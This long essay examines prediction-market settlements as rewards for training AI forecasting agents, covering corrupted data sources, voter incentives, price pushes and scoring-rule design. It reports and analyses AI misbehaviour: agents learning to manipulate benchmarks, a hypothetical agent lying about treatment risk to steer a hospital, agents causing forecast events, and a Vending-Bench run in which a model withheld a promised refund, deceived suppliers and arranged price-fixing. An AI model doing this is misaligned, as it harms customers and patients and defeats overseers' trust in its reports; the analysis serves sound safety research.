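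Nobody has publicly shown why the edit happened. ISW removed one researcher's name from its maps and website on November 18, and a source told Responsible Statecraft that the organisation had fired him. ISW didn't confirm this. The edit appeared just before the settlement and vanished just after it, which is hard to explain as a mistake, but the published reports contain no evidence that the person who made it had placed a bet or taken money from someone who had.

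This settlement most clearly failed the criterion that people should be able to correct an error before the reward arrives. ISW found and removed the false advance within hours, but the winners already had their money, and the reports mention no reversal. ISW says its map doesn't show the battlefield in real time and that analysts may revise any change during the working day, so the contract treated a map that was still open to revision as final.

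ISW has since started to put one note on the map while its analysts are making changes and another when the day's version is final. A contract that waited for the second note would have avoided this error but settled some hours later. It would give less protection against an insider who could alter both the note and the map.

The person who made the edit apparently lost a job over it. That may be a severe penalty for one person, but a market's designer can't set it, because ISW is not part of the market. ISW told 404 Media that it "strenuously objects" to the use of its maps for settling bets and has never consented to it. It earns nothing from the contracts, so it has little reason to pay for the security that a $1.3 million bet needs.

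Responsible Statecraft also cites a writer's view, from late 2025, that the legal penalties for insider trading on prediction markets were "virtually non-existent". El País reports that by April 2026, American prosecutors had charged a soldier with profiting on Polymarket from his knowledge of the operation to capture Venezuela's president. He is accused of using secret information, not of changing a source, but the case makes the risk of prosecution harder to dismiss.

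### Cases that nobody counts

After the Myrnohrad edit, traders looked for others and pointed to October 29, when ISW's map showed Russia holding a railway in the city of Kupiansk just before another contract settled. Two rival maps, Deep State and Liveuamap, didn't show this advance. This could be a second false edit or an honest disagreement. Analysts often can't tell exactly where a front line runs, and fighting around the railway continued for weeks.

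Nobody can estimate from such reports how often settlements are corrupt. Traders who have lost money are quick to allege fraud, which would make the count too high, while corruption that nobody notices is never counted. The Paris readings came to light partly because they were so extreme, and partly because the meteorologist Ruben Hallali watches that station closely. His firm certifies insurance policies that pay out according to the station's readings. Two known cases would mean about four in total if observers catch half of all false readings, or about forty if they catch one in twenty. There is no good evidence for either rate.

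### Leaning on a reporter

A contract that settles on news reports gives traders a reason to influence journalists. Insurance Journal reports that an Israeli journalist claimed Polymarket users pressured him to change a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem. It covers the claim in a single sentence and does not say whether he changed the story.

If his account is right, the attempt required almost nothing of the traders. Sending a message to a reporter takes less effort than entering airport grounds and, unless the message contains a threat, carries less obvious legal risk. The attempt would also have been harder to detect. The Paris reading differed from those of other thermometers, but a journalist may be the only person who has looked into a particular strike, and newspapers correct their stories every day for good reasons. Requiring several reports gives a contract some protection,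 provided that the other outlets did their own reporting and didn't copy the first.

Some publications are much harder to tamper with than the map of Myrnohrad, which was public but could be changed overnight by its publisher. In October 2024, Polymarket offered a contract on whom an HBO documentary would name as Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, and it drew $44 million in trading. *SoK* records several fakes that people circulated in the days before the broadcast, including an email supposedly leaked from an HBO executive and a set of closing credits. The fakes hardly moved the price, and they couldn't have changed the settlement, because the film was broadcast in its final form to a large audience and anyone watching could hear it name Peter Todd.

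### When token holders vote

The remaining cases are disputes about the ruling. In one, UMA's token holders voted on how to settle a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the Trump administration before April 2025. *SoK* cites this vote as an example of large holders openly backing a wrong outcome early, which may make others afraid to vote for the right one.

The fear is rational under UMA's rules. Suppose a small holder earns $1 for voting with the eventual majority and loses $2 for voting against it. She knows the right answer is "no" but thinks there is a 60% chance that "yes" will win. On average, she would lose $0.80 by voting "no" (0.4 × $1 − 0.6 × $2) and $0.20 by voting "yes" (0.6 × $1 − 0.4 × $2), so she does better by voting for the answer she knows is false.

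A heavier penalty makes this worse. If she would lose $10 for being in the minority, voting "no" costs her $5.60 on average and voting "yes" costs $3.40, so the advantage of the false answer, "yes", grows from 60 cents to $2.20. A voter who cares only about the reward and penalty will vote for whichever side she thinks is more likely to win, whatever the amounts. The system usually works because voters expect each other to choose the truth when it is obvious. It is least reliable when a question is ambiguous or a few large holders have already revealed how they will vote.

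The five largest wallets hold 45.6% of the votes. If a ruling needs 65%, their owners can't pass one without other voters, but they can block any ruling by all opposing it, since the other voters have only 54.4%. One person may own several wallets, so the real concentration may be higher.

These figures describe UMA's voters in general. *SoK* doesn't report the vote count in the minerals dispute, so it can't show whether large holders decided the result alone or smaller ones followed them. It also doesn't say whether the payout stood. It's unclear what the corruption cost, if it was corruption. The main cost to large holders would be a fall in the price of their tokens, which would also make it cheaper to buy the votes for another attack.

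*SoK* suggests several changes to the design of these votes. Secret ballots would stop voters from following a large holder's lead. Choosing voters at random for each dispute would make it harder to know whose votes to buy, and an appeal could go to a larger panel with a higher bond. These changes would make votes harder to corrupt, but they wouldn't help much when honest voters can't tell what the answer is.

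### Questions with no agreed answer

Disputes over what a contract's words mean happen more often than its yes-or-no form suggests. One Polymarket contract asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. He appeared in a single-breasted jacket with matching trousers and patch pockets on the chest, and news outlets disagreed on whether it was a suit. A better sensor would not have settled the dispute, because everyone could see the clothes and disagreed only about what the word in the contract meant. When Polymarket later offered a contract on whether Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin would hug, it included a paragraph defining a hug.

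A different problem arose in 2022, when *Time* named both Zelensky and "the Spirit of Ukraine" as its Person of the Year. The contract was on whether he would be "the" winner. A rule for ties, written in advance, would have resolved this.

Other contracts had no neutral source to consult. One depended on whether an American strike had destroyed an Iranian nuclear facility, but the two countries gave different accounts and no independent inspector could visit the site. Another was on who would win Venezuela's presidential election. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while international media and election monitors reported that his opponent, Edmundo González, had received more votes. Either the official declaration or the best estimate of the votes would have been a defensible basis for settlement. *SoK* recommends avoiding such questions or adding an "unverified" outcome.

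A ruling on one of these contracts determines which traders get paid, but as a training label it may record only how the voters interpreted a word. An agent that forecast the Venezuelan vote count correctly could receive the worst possible score because the contract depended on the declaration, and training would then adjust the agent as if it had been wrong about Venezuela.

Polymarket can publish a note of "additional context" while people are still trading, to clear up a question the original wording left open. This may prevent a dispute, but it can also change what the contract means after some traders have bought it. Polymarket tries to be fair to them by announcing the note in advance and cancelling standing orders before it appears. These steps don't protect an agent that gave its forecast a week earlier, and the contract may settle on a slightly different question from the one the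 agent was asked. The developer can save the wording on the day of the forecast, compare it with the wording at settlement, and leave out any contract whose meaning has changed.

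## Trading data and simulations of settlement manipulation

A trader can also change a contract's result by trading the asset it tracks, without tampering with the data source or disputing the rules. In February 2026, Polymarket launched a five-minute contract on the price of Bitcoin. It pays $1 if the price at the end of the five minutes is at least as high as at the start, and nothing otherwise. Until August, the contract settled on a single closing price from Chainlink, a data service that combines prices from many exchanges. Anyone who held the contract could try to move that price by buying or selling Bitcoin in the last few seconds.

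*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* studies this tactic with trading data and a mathematical model. Dai, Jia and Yu published it in June 2026 and extended it in November. In their account, Chainlink reports the price correctly and the contract pays the correct side under its rules, but the label is still corrupt because a trader moved the price to get that result. This is outcome manipulation, and a better oracle wouldn't prevent it.

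### When a push pays

Suppose a trader holds 10,000 "up" contracts. Ten seconds before the close, Bitcoin is slightly below its opening price, and "up" has a 30% chance. If she buys $2 million of Bitcoin, the price will rise enough to increase that chance to 70%. Her buying also raises the average price she pays by 0.1%, so she loses $2,000 when she sells the Bitcoin after the price falls back. The extra 40 percentage points are worth 10,000 × $0.40 = $4,000, so she expects to make $2,000 overall. The price she paid for the contracts doesn't affect this calculation, because she has already spent that money.

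In general, if she holds n contracts, and a push that costs C raises their chance of paying from p₀ to p₁, it pays when

n(p₁ − p₀) > C.

With only 4,000 contracts she would gain $1,600, less than the cost. The push would also lose money if Bitcoin were so far below its opening price that the same purchase raised the chance from 1% to 3%, since that would be worth only $200.

### The last ten seconds

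Dai and colleagues looked for price pushes on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, where prices usually stay within a few hundredths of a percent of Chainlink's. They compared trading between February 12 and April 8, 2026, with trading from July to early October 2025, before Polymarket offered these contracts. The imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds, relative to the rest of the five minutes, was 50% larger after the launch than before.

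News can also cause a burst of one-sided trading, but a price that moves on news should not reverse. About a tenth of the price movement in the last ten seconds reversed within the next ten. The burst was also largest where it could change the result. In about 6% of the contracts, "up" cost between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the close. The burst in those contracts was 3.9 times as large as in the others, and about a quarter of the price movement reversed.

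The Bitcoin buy orders arrived all at once at the end, which Dai and colleagues treat as evidence against an innocent explanation, that market makers, who continually offer to buy and sell, had sold "up" contracts and were buying Bitcoin to protect themselves. They argue that such buying would build up gradually as the contracts sold.

To find the contracts that pushes had probably affected, they selected the tenth whose final burst was largest relative to ordinary trading in the same five minutes. That gave 1,613 of 16,073 contracts, but the cutoff is a convention, so the figure doesn't mean traders manipulated one contract in ten. The table shows how often the underdog (the side traders thought less likely) won. A "large push" is a burst above the cutoff that went against the favourite.

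| Market's confidence in the favourite | Feb–Apr: ordinary contracts | Feb–Apr: large push | After Aug 14: ordinary contracts | After Aug 14: large push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41.4% | 65.4% | 46.3% | 23.5% |
| 60–70% | 29.1% | 68.3% | 32.9% | 16.0% |
| 70–80% | 17.7% | 54.3% | 24.4% | 22.5% |
| 80–90% | 8.7% | 54.4% | 13.2% | 12.0% |
| 90–100% | 1.0% | 34.2% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

The figures for February to April don't prove intent. A large order can move the price across the line whatever its purpose, and Dai and colleagues picked these contracts because the orders were large. On August 14, Polymarket began settling the five-minute contract on the average price over the last 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds moved the settlement price only a sixth as far. Under that rule, if the trader's $2 million purchase raised her chance from 30% to about 37%, she would gain $700 and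 lose $2,000.

After the change, large pushes no longer helped the underdog. The extra burst in evenly balanced contracts and the price reversal also disappeared. This is the strongest evidence that traders had been aiming at the settlement price, because ordinary Bitcoin traders would have no reason to respond to Polymarket's rules. The comparison is imperfect because Dai and colleagues measured the market's confidence 60 seconds before the close under the new rule and ten seconds before it under the old one. Bloomberg had also reported their findings about three weeks before the change, which may have deterred some traders.

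Longer contracts also seem safer. Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract had the same settlement rule, but its launch increased the final imbalance by only about 7%, with no detectable effect on the price. Over a longer period, the price usually moves too far from its starting point for one push to bring it back.

The table also allows a rough estimate of how many labels the pushes changed. Between February and April, underdogs won about 410 of the 804 contracts with a large push against the favourite. At the ordinary rates they would have won about 130. If pushes caused the whole difference, they changed about 280 results, or less than 2% of all the contracts. That is a small share of a training set, but in about 100 of those cases the favourite had looked at least 90% certain to win ten seconds earlier, and a good forecaster would have received close to the maximum penalty for each.

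### Who won and who lost

Polymarket records trades on a public blockchain, so Dai and colleagues could add up the profits of each digital wallet. They called a wallet a manipulator if it had traded in at least five of the 1,613 contracts and made at least $2,000 on them overall. Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 met both criteria. These wallets made $8.2 million on the heavily pushed contracts and roughly broke even on the rest. Market makers lost $0.6 million on the pushed contracts, and everyone else lost $7.6 million.

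The $8.2 million probably overstates what manipulators earned. Among so many wallets, some will win $2,000 by luck, and the selection criteria count them too. The group broke even on other contracts, but that doesn't rule out luck, because lucky winners would also do no better than anyone else there. The same problem affects a comparison across the August change. Dai and colleagues used the same criteria to pick 921 wallets from the 79 days before it. Those wallets had made $7.4 million on heavily pushed contracts, and they made $8,000 in the 79 days after the new rule was fully in force. Some of that fall would have happened anyway if luck had put some of them on the list. A better test would be whether wallets picked in one month kept winning in the next while the old rule still applied. The evidence from the bursts and reversals doesn't depend on how the wallets were selected.

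### Why the Bitcoin price becomes less informative

When somebody buys Bitcoin, a market maker on the exchange normally raises the price a little, because the buyer may know something about its value. If a late purchase might be an attempt to move the closing price, it is weaker evidence of what Bitcoin is worth, so the market maker raises the price by less. This also reduces the effect of purchases by informed buyers. Dai and colleagues prove that in their model the closing price is always less informative about the asset's value when a manipulator may be present. This is partly because the model is simplified to allow only one order in its final stage, so a manipulator who trades in that stage takes the place of somebody who might have been informed.

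The market maker's caution also harms ordinary buyers of the contract. In one worked example, a buyer pays 50 cents for "up", which would have a 50% chance of paying out without manipulators. If the price falls early and somebody then buys Bitcoin for an ordinary reason, the price recovers less than it otherwise would, and the buyer's chance drops to 47%.

The trading data only partly support the model. Market makers on Binance offered about 19% more Bitcoin near the current price as evenly balanced contracts closed, which makes sense if they thought late orders carried little information. Uninformed trading would also explain the reversals. But the model predicts that market makers on the prediction market profit from manipulation, whereas in the data they lost money on the heavily pushed contracts.

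### A learning agent with the same incentive

The owners of those wallets may be people or programs, and nobody has observed their intentions. In a simulation, researchers know what an agent's payoff depends on. In 2023, Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman reported a simulated market in which an agent learned to manipulate a financial benchmark that determined part of its payoff. This is early evidence that trial and error can lead an agent to the same kind of strategy, but it doesn't show how easily an agent would find one on a real exchange.

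Language models have since traded real contracts, for instance in the Prediction Arena benchmark. We can't tell from their profits alone whether any of them moved a settlement price. An agent that was rewarded for profit on five-minute Bitcoin contracts and could also trade Bitcoin would have the same incentive as the trader with 10,000 contracts. It wouldn't need to understand the tactic at first, because training would reinforce any late purchase that happened to change the result.

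### Making a false ruling unprofitable

An averaged price does not help settle contracts that people have to interpret. For these, *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a settlement system that separates acquiring an outcome, which produces a candidate answer, from validating it, which makes the answer final. Liu and colleagues object that UMA's token holders settle disputes by vote without any independent check. Their example is the contract on the Ukrainian minerals deal, whose final settlement was "yes" although no qualifying agreement existed yet.

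Their design keeps UMA's open proposals and its vote, but voters must first commit a stake, which is money they can lose. The contract pays out once the vote is decisive, but the stakes stay locked for a period during which anyone who thinks the vote was wrong can post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer. If the reviewer agrees, voters who backed the false answer lose their stakes, which are used to compensate the traders they harmed.

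The attackers in the model are voters who care only about money. They may hold bets on the contract, take payments from someone who does, and coordinate their votes. Let π be the most that a false ruling could earn them, and α the share of the vote they need to control. The system accepts a contract for voting only if the total stake W satisfies

W ≥ π/α.

UMA's threshold is 65%, so if a false ruling could earn $650,000, voters must commit at least $1 million. Attackers then have to risk at least $650,000 to gain $650,000. But voters may pledge the same money to several contracts, so attackers with $650,000 could corrupt two such contracts and gain $1.3 million. To prevent this, the system divides each contract's required stake among its voters and rejects a contract if any voter's combined share across contracts would exceed the money that voter has available. Liu and colleagues prove that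 no group of voters can then profit from corrupting any accepted contract.

They also calculated what it would cost to attract enough voters, using 3,029 challenged Polymarket contracts and the stakes that UMA's voters actually held. In 24 cases, the total available stake would have been too small. For 99% of the others, a reward of about $120 was enough if checking the answer cost a voter $1 on average, and about $480 if it cost $4. These rewards are simulated because the system has never run. They are low partly because one or a few large voters can often supply all the stake needed, so the design does little to reduce UMA's dependence on large holders.

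The proof assumes that each contract has one correct answer, that voters can find it in public evidence, that somebody appeals every corrupt vote in time, and that the reviewer always judges correctly. The system therefore still relies on a trusted authority, but needs it less often. The guarantee covers only the ruling, not the data it is based on. If a contract's rules name a thermometer that somebody has heated, or a Bitcoin price that a trader has manipulated, voters who accept the resulting figure are following the rules and lose nothing.

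The reviewer can punish voters but can't reverse the result, so a false "yes" stays on the record even after it is known to be false. A developer who used these settlements as labels would have to wait for the stakes to unlock, a period Liu and colleagues provisionally set at 48 hours, and use the reviewer's decision to correct any false labels.

### AI systems as resolvers

In their cheapest scenario, Liu and colleagues assume that voters use AI to check an answer for about 20 cents. An operator could go further and let an AI system make the ruling. According to the Yale thesis *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Chainlink Labs tested such a system in 2025 on 1,660 settled Polymarket contracts. The system was right on 99.7% of sports questions, but only 85.0% of cryptocurrency questions and 84.3% of political ones. It often struggled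 to work out when a political or financial development had taken place, which is easier to do for a match because it has a definite end and a published score.

These figures may be too favourable. Each contract had over $100,000 in trading, so there was probably plenty of news about the event it covered, and Chainlink Labs didn't exclude events that might have been in the model's training data.

The thesis tested three language models on 1,189 Kalshi questions, giving each the same search results. The best single model was right 82.4% of the time. A vote weighted by the models' confidence raised this to 83.4%. The weighted vote was right on 92.9% of sports questions, but only 66.1% of those on cryptocurrency and 58.0% of those on companies. If the models' errors had been independent, a simple majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time.

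Accuracy fell to 76.1% when the models could read each other's reasoning and reconsider. The thesis attributes this to persuasive but wrong arguments, but its figures suggest that most of the drop came before the debate began, perhaps because the versions with and without discussion used different prompts. The models changed just 88 answers, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. When all three agreed before any discussion, they were right 80.2% of the time, compared with 88.3% for unanimous answers in the version without discussion.

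### What a 15% error does to a reward

Suppose a resolver gives the wrong label 15% of the time, at random. An event with a true chance q then gets a "yes" label with probability

0.85q + 0.15(1 − q) = 0.15 + 0.7q.

If each label has a 15% chance of being wrong, an event with a 90% chance of happening has a 78% chance of being labeled as having happened. An agent trained on the Brier score gets the best average score by predicting the label, so it learns to forecast 78%. For an event that is certain to happen, forecasting 100% gives an average penalty of 0.15, while forecasting 85% gives 0.1275. The difference of 0.0225 is nearly as large as the improvement of 0.025 that Turtel and colleagues' best model gained from training on outcomes.

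A reward only for picking the right side is less affected. A correct answer earns the point 85% of the time and a wrong one 15% of the time, so the average advantage of a correct answer falls from 1 point to 0.7. Training still favours correct answers but needs more examples.

Mistakes that follow a pattern do more harm than random ones, because an agent can learn the pattern. One question in the thesis was whether the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, would rise above 6,699.99 before 2026. It did, but the search returned only old forecasts, and all three models answered "no" because they found no report of the rise. In all four failures that the thesis describes in detail, the event had happened and all three models answered "no". Four examples can't establish a general bias, but if a resolver did tend to treat missing evidence as a "no", an agent would earn more by predicting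 which events would get little coverage than by predicting which would happen.

### When related models act and judge

The models in the thesis often made the same mistakes. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. Suppose DeepSeek's answers had been an agent's work, and the agent had been rewarded for each answer Llama marked correct. Llama would have approved about 161 of the roughly 209 wrong answers, compared with about 39 if the two models' mistakes had been unrelated, and training would have reinforced the mistakes it approved. Llama would also have rejected about 62 of the 980 correct answers.

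The third model, from OpenAI, had less in common with the other two, but as the judge it would still have approved about 137 of the 209. Some of this overlap comes from the shared search results, which sometimes lacked the answer. A judge that gathered its own evidence might therefore do better. The models were also answering questions about past events, and agents doing long tasks may make different mistakes.

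A developer could keep only the labels on which several models agree. When all three models agreed with high average confidence, they were right 97.9% of the time, but this covered only 47% of the questions. People would have to settle the rest, or the agent would train only on questions that models find easy. When the models agreed without high confidence, they were right only 75.4% of the time. If the judge is a copy of the agent, even confident agreement is poor evidence that the answer is right.

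## What an accurate settlement leaves out

An agent trained on contract settlements could learn to do harm even if every sensor works, no voter takes a bribe, and every contract settles correctly. This is because a correct settlement records what happened but not who caused it.

### Forecasting an event the agent can cause

Even a forecaster who knows an event's true chance p has an expected Brier penalty of p(1 − p), which is 0.21 at p = 0.7. If an agent is forecasting whether forty flights will leave late tomorrow and can edit the departure schedule, it can reduce the penalty to zero by making the delays either certain or impossible. Raising their chance only from 70% to 90% still lowers the expected penalty to 0.09. The agent gains most from control when the outcome is most uncertain. Full control removes an expected penalty of 0.25 at p = 0.5, but less than 0.05 at p = 0.95.

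Switching to another proper scoring rule doesn't help. Hudson (2025) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that all strictly proper rules give better expected scores when outcomes are more predictable.

*The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the simplest precaution, which is to refuse to list contracts that give traders a reason to cause the event they are betting on. But some of the forecasts a developer most wants are about events the agent controls, such as whether its repair will work or when it will finish.

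### Charging for the bad outcome

*Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) studies scoring rules that keep forecasts honest without giving forecasters a reason to act against whoever is paying them. Its motivating cases include a market on terrorist attacks, which might reward an attacker, and a company's internal market on a product launch, which might reward sabotage.

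A small change to the Brier score shows how such a rule can work. Suppose the developer adds 1 to the penalty whenever the flights leave late, whatever the agent forecast. An honest agent's expected penalty is then

p(1 − p) + p.

The expected penalty is 0.91 at p = 0.7 and 1 at p = 1, so the agent would now increase its penalty by causing the delays and reduce it to 0 by preventing them. The agent still does best by forecasting honestly, since its forecast doesn't affect the surcharge. A surcharge of 0.2 would be too small, because the expected penalty would be 0.35 at p = 0.7 but 0.2 if the agent made the delays certain.

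The developer has to know in advance which outcome is worse and describe it well. An agent could avoid this surcharge by cancelling the flights, because a cancelled flight never leaves late.

The remedy is also expensive when the forecasters are people. Shi and colleagues show that with n forecasters, any mechanism with this safeguard must, in the worst case, pay out more than one without it, by a factor roughly proportional to n. If any of 50 employees could sabotage a launch, each of them may need a stake in its success. The expense matters much less in training, where reward points cost the developer nothing.

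Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Your Own Effort*, consider a worker who helps a manager predict how long a task will take and then carries it out. If their score depends only on the error in the prediction, the two can predict 15 days for a ten-day job, idle until day 15 and score perfectly. Bacon and colleagues propose a family of rules that gives both people the score

f(x) + 2cxy − cy²,

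where x is the actual time, y is the predicted time, c is a positive number, and f falls fast enough that finishing sooner always raises the score. For jobs that take less than 20 days, f(x) = −40x and c = 1 will do. An honest prediction of ten days, followed by ten days of work, scores −300. Predicting 15 days and finishing in ten scores −325, and predicting 15 and idling until then scores −375.

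They assume that the worker can't claim to have finished before the task is complete, but a software agent may well be able to. It could install a careless repair on day six and score higher than the honest worker, because the formula doesn't include the quality of the work.

### Forecasts that nobody reads

Some forecasts change events only because people read them. A prediction that a bank will fail, for example, can start a run on it. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a remedy called the counterfactual oracle. A random device occasionally hides a forecast from everyone until the outcome is known, and the developer scores only the hidden forecasts. The agent then does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. It gains nothing by frightening depositors, because they don't see any scored forecast until the outcome is known.

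The drawback is a shortage of feedback. If the device hides one forecast in a hundred, a developer needs about 35,000 forecasts to collect 350 scores, roughly the number needed to distinguish a typical agent from the market.

The answers also describe what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. If the agent gives a bank a 60% chance of failing and a regulator then rescues it, the forecast was right about what would have happened otherwise. That may be what a regulator wants, but a depositor who wants to know whether the bank will survive needs a different forecast. The method also assumes that the agent can influence events only through the people who read its forecast, but hiding the forecast doesn't stop an agent from editing the departure schedule.

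### When the forecast decides what happens

Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. A forecast of 90% is far too high because it triggers the extra care, and a forecast of 20% is far too low because it doesn't. The most accurate forecast by Brier score is exactly 70%, with an expected penalty of 0.2² + 0.09 = 0.13, but it leaves the patient without extra care and with a 90% risk of death.

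The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one with the care and one without. Honest answers of 20% and 90% would lead the hospital to give the care, and the agent's expected penalty would be 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. But if the agent says the risk with care is 95%, the care looks useless and the hospital withholds it. The agent is then scored on its other forecast, 90%, which is correct, and its expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Nobody discovers the lie, because no patient of this type gets the care.

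In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that this problem is general. If a decision maker always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can make a single forecaster reliably honest about the options. Markets have the same weakness when people use their prices to make decisions. Brown and McCormick hoped to build a system for group decisions on market prices. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), their paper, cites the result as one reason this is hard, because a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision may profit by getting a worse option chosen.

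One solution is to try every option occasionally. Yiling Chen and three co-authors showed in 2011 that this can give forecasters an incentive to be honest, if the decision maker gives every option some chance of being chosen and knows exactly what that chance is. Rare choices then count for more in the score. But if the hospital withheld care at random from 1% of 1,000 such patients, about seven more people would die. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) used decision markets to train simulated agents that each held part of the information needed for a series of choices. The agents learned to choose well. Trying every option is much easier in a simulation, because bad choices hurt nobody.

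Another way is to reward good results. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an option and predicts its outcome. Hudson summarises their approach as rewarding the expert in proportion to how much the decision maker values the outcome, and objects that this requires people to put all their values into numbers. If the hospital rewarded a low death rate, for example, an agent could earn the reward by recommending that dying patients be transferred elsewhere.

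### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's own solution is to ask two or more agents for forecasts and score each by how much it beats the others. With two agents, each one's score is its rival's penalty minus its own, so the scores add up to zero. For each option, the hospital uses the more favourable forecast.

Suppose one agent claims that the risk with care is 95% and its rival honestly says 20%. The hospital believes the lower figure and gives the care. The liar's expected penalty is 0.75² + 0.16 = 0.7225 and the rival's is 0.16, so the liar scores 0.16 − 0.7225 = −0.5625. If both agents tell the same lie, both score zero, but either could gain 0.5625 by switching to the truth. An agent no longer gains by steering the hospital towards a more predictable option, because that makes the task equally easy for both agents. Hudson proves that honest answers from all the agents are always an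 equilibrium, meaning that none can gain by changing its answer alone. There may be other equilibria, but the decision maker gets the best option in all of them. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum scoring achieves this.

Hudson tested the idea in a small artificial world with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker favoured the actions with the best forecasts. Hudson deliberately designed the training to account for how each forecast would affect the decision, which encouraged manipulation.

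Models without a competitor became the most accurate about whichever action the decision maker chose, because they had steered the decision maker towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy rose and the results kept improving.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same model removed the habit faster and more thoroughly than training that only took away the incentive to manipulate. When the two forecasts were identical, it did about as well as taking away the incentive.

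The proofs assume that all the agents know the same things. If the rival knows nothing and always says 50%, its Brier penalty is always 0.25. Subtracting a constant doesn't change what the agent should do, so the agent again has a reason to favour predictable options. A developer could give the agents the same information by using copies of one model, but if each copy expects the other to do whatever it does, both will always expect a score of zero, and neither has a reason to tell the truth.

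Competition can also increase the incentive to manipulate outcomes when agents can do more than forecast. Suppose two agents would both honestly give the forty late flights a 70% chance. If one of them secretly arranges the delays and forecasts 100%, its penalty is zero and its rival's is 0.09. Zero-sum scoring rewards private information, which includes an agent's own plans. The method therefore suits systems that only forecast. An agent that runs an airport also needs something like the surcharge and someone to monitor its actions.

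### What a true outcome omits

Even an agent that improves an outcome honestly may neglect whatever the outcome doesn't measure. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A bonus for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others.

Suppose an agent has ten hours to work on an online shop. It can reduce the number of lost orders, which the owner counts, or make the code easier for the next engineer to understand, which nobody measures. Say that h hours on either job are worth $100 × √h to the owner. An even split is worth about $447, and ten hours on lost orders alone is worth about $316. An agent that earns nothing extra for either job can follow an instruction to split its time evenly. If it earns even a hundredth of a point for each order it saves, it earns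 the most by spending all ten hours on orders. Using the count of lost orders as a reward therefore leaves the owner about $131 worse off, even though the count is perfectly accurate.

Holmström and Milgrom used this kind of reasoning to explain why employers often pay a fixed wage rather than a bonus. Their conclusion assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. The same may be true of an agent that has learned good habits from earlier training, but a developer who drops the outcome reward needs another source for those habits, probably people's opinions of the work.

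They also suggested giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different workers. The owner could have one agent reduce lost orders and another tidy the code. This helps only if the jobs are separate, and the first agent may still leave the code in a mess that the second can't repair.

### A vending machine's bank balance

In Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, starting with $500. It orders stock, sets prices, and exchanges emails with suppliers and customers. Its score is its final bank balance, a single number that can leave out some of what the agent did.

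In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had finished with an average of $8,017, compared with $5,478 for the previous leader, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Claude also promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it, and gave suppliers false information to get lower prices. In a version where several agents ran competing machines, it persuaded its rivals to agree on prices and directed them to expensive suppliers.

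The bank balance was correct throughout, but an unpaid refund raises it by the amount the customer is owed. An owner who saw only the two balances could not have told whether the money came from selling good stock or from breaking promises to customers, and would have chosen Claude.

Andon Labs had told the agents to do whatever it took to maximise the balance, and the customers weren't real, so the test doesn't show how Claude would treat people in an actual shop. The test also didn't involve any training, but if a developer trained a model on the balance, the algorithm would reinforce the broken promise along with the good purchasing decisions.

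The price agreement is probably not specific to one model. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which simple pricing programs learned, without communicating, to charge more than competition should allow. They also cite experiments in which language models did so even when told not to.

A developer could subtract unpaid refunds from the score and add a penalty for fixing prices, but these changes address only the misconduct somebody has already noticed. Finding the rest means reading a year of emails, and the developer wanted an outcome signal partly to avoid that. Random audits would take less work than reading every email.

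### Questions that no market settles

Markets also don't cover most of the questions an agent's work depends on. Chen and colleagues note that only prominent questions attract much trading, because people trade on what has their attention. No exchange will list a contract on whether one shop's checkout page loses orders in March, for example.

A sponsor can pay for a market that wouldn't otherwise exist. The usual tool is the logarithmic market scoring rule, a formula that lets a program quote prices and accept any trade. If traders hold y "yes" contracts and n "no" contracts, the total they have paid in is the change since the start in

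b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)),

where b sets how many contracts it takes to move the price. For a yes-or-no question that starts at 50 cents, the sponsor can lose at most b × ln 2. With b = 100, that is about $69.

Suppose a trader thinks the true chance is 80%. She can buy about 139 "yes" contracts for $92, which moves the price to 80 cents. If she is right, her expected profit is about $19. A sponsor could open 1,000 obscure markets for at most $69,000, but $19 is too little to pay someone to spend a day investigating a checkout page. AI traders may do the research more cheaply, which is one reason Chen and colleagues expect markets to cover new questions.

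A subsidy produces a price for a thirty-year question, but it doesn't settle the question any sooner. Some questions, such as whether a repair was the best one available, may never have an observable answer.

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2023) proposes a market for such questions that pays traders according to the last trader's forecast. The final few traders get a flat fee, so they have no financial reason to distort that forecast. In the example, the trader who moved the price from 50 to 80 cents would earn about $19 if the last forecast were 80%, the same as her expected profit in an ordinary market, and lose about $22 if it were 50%.

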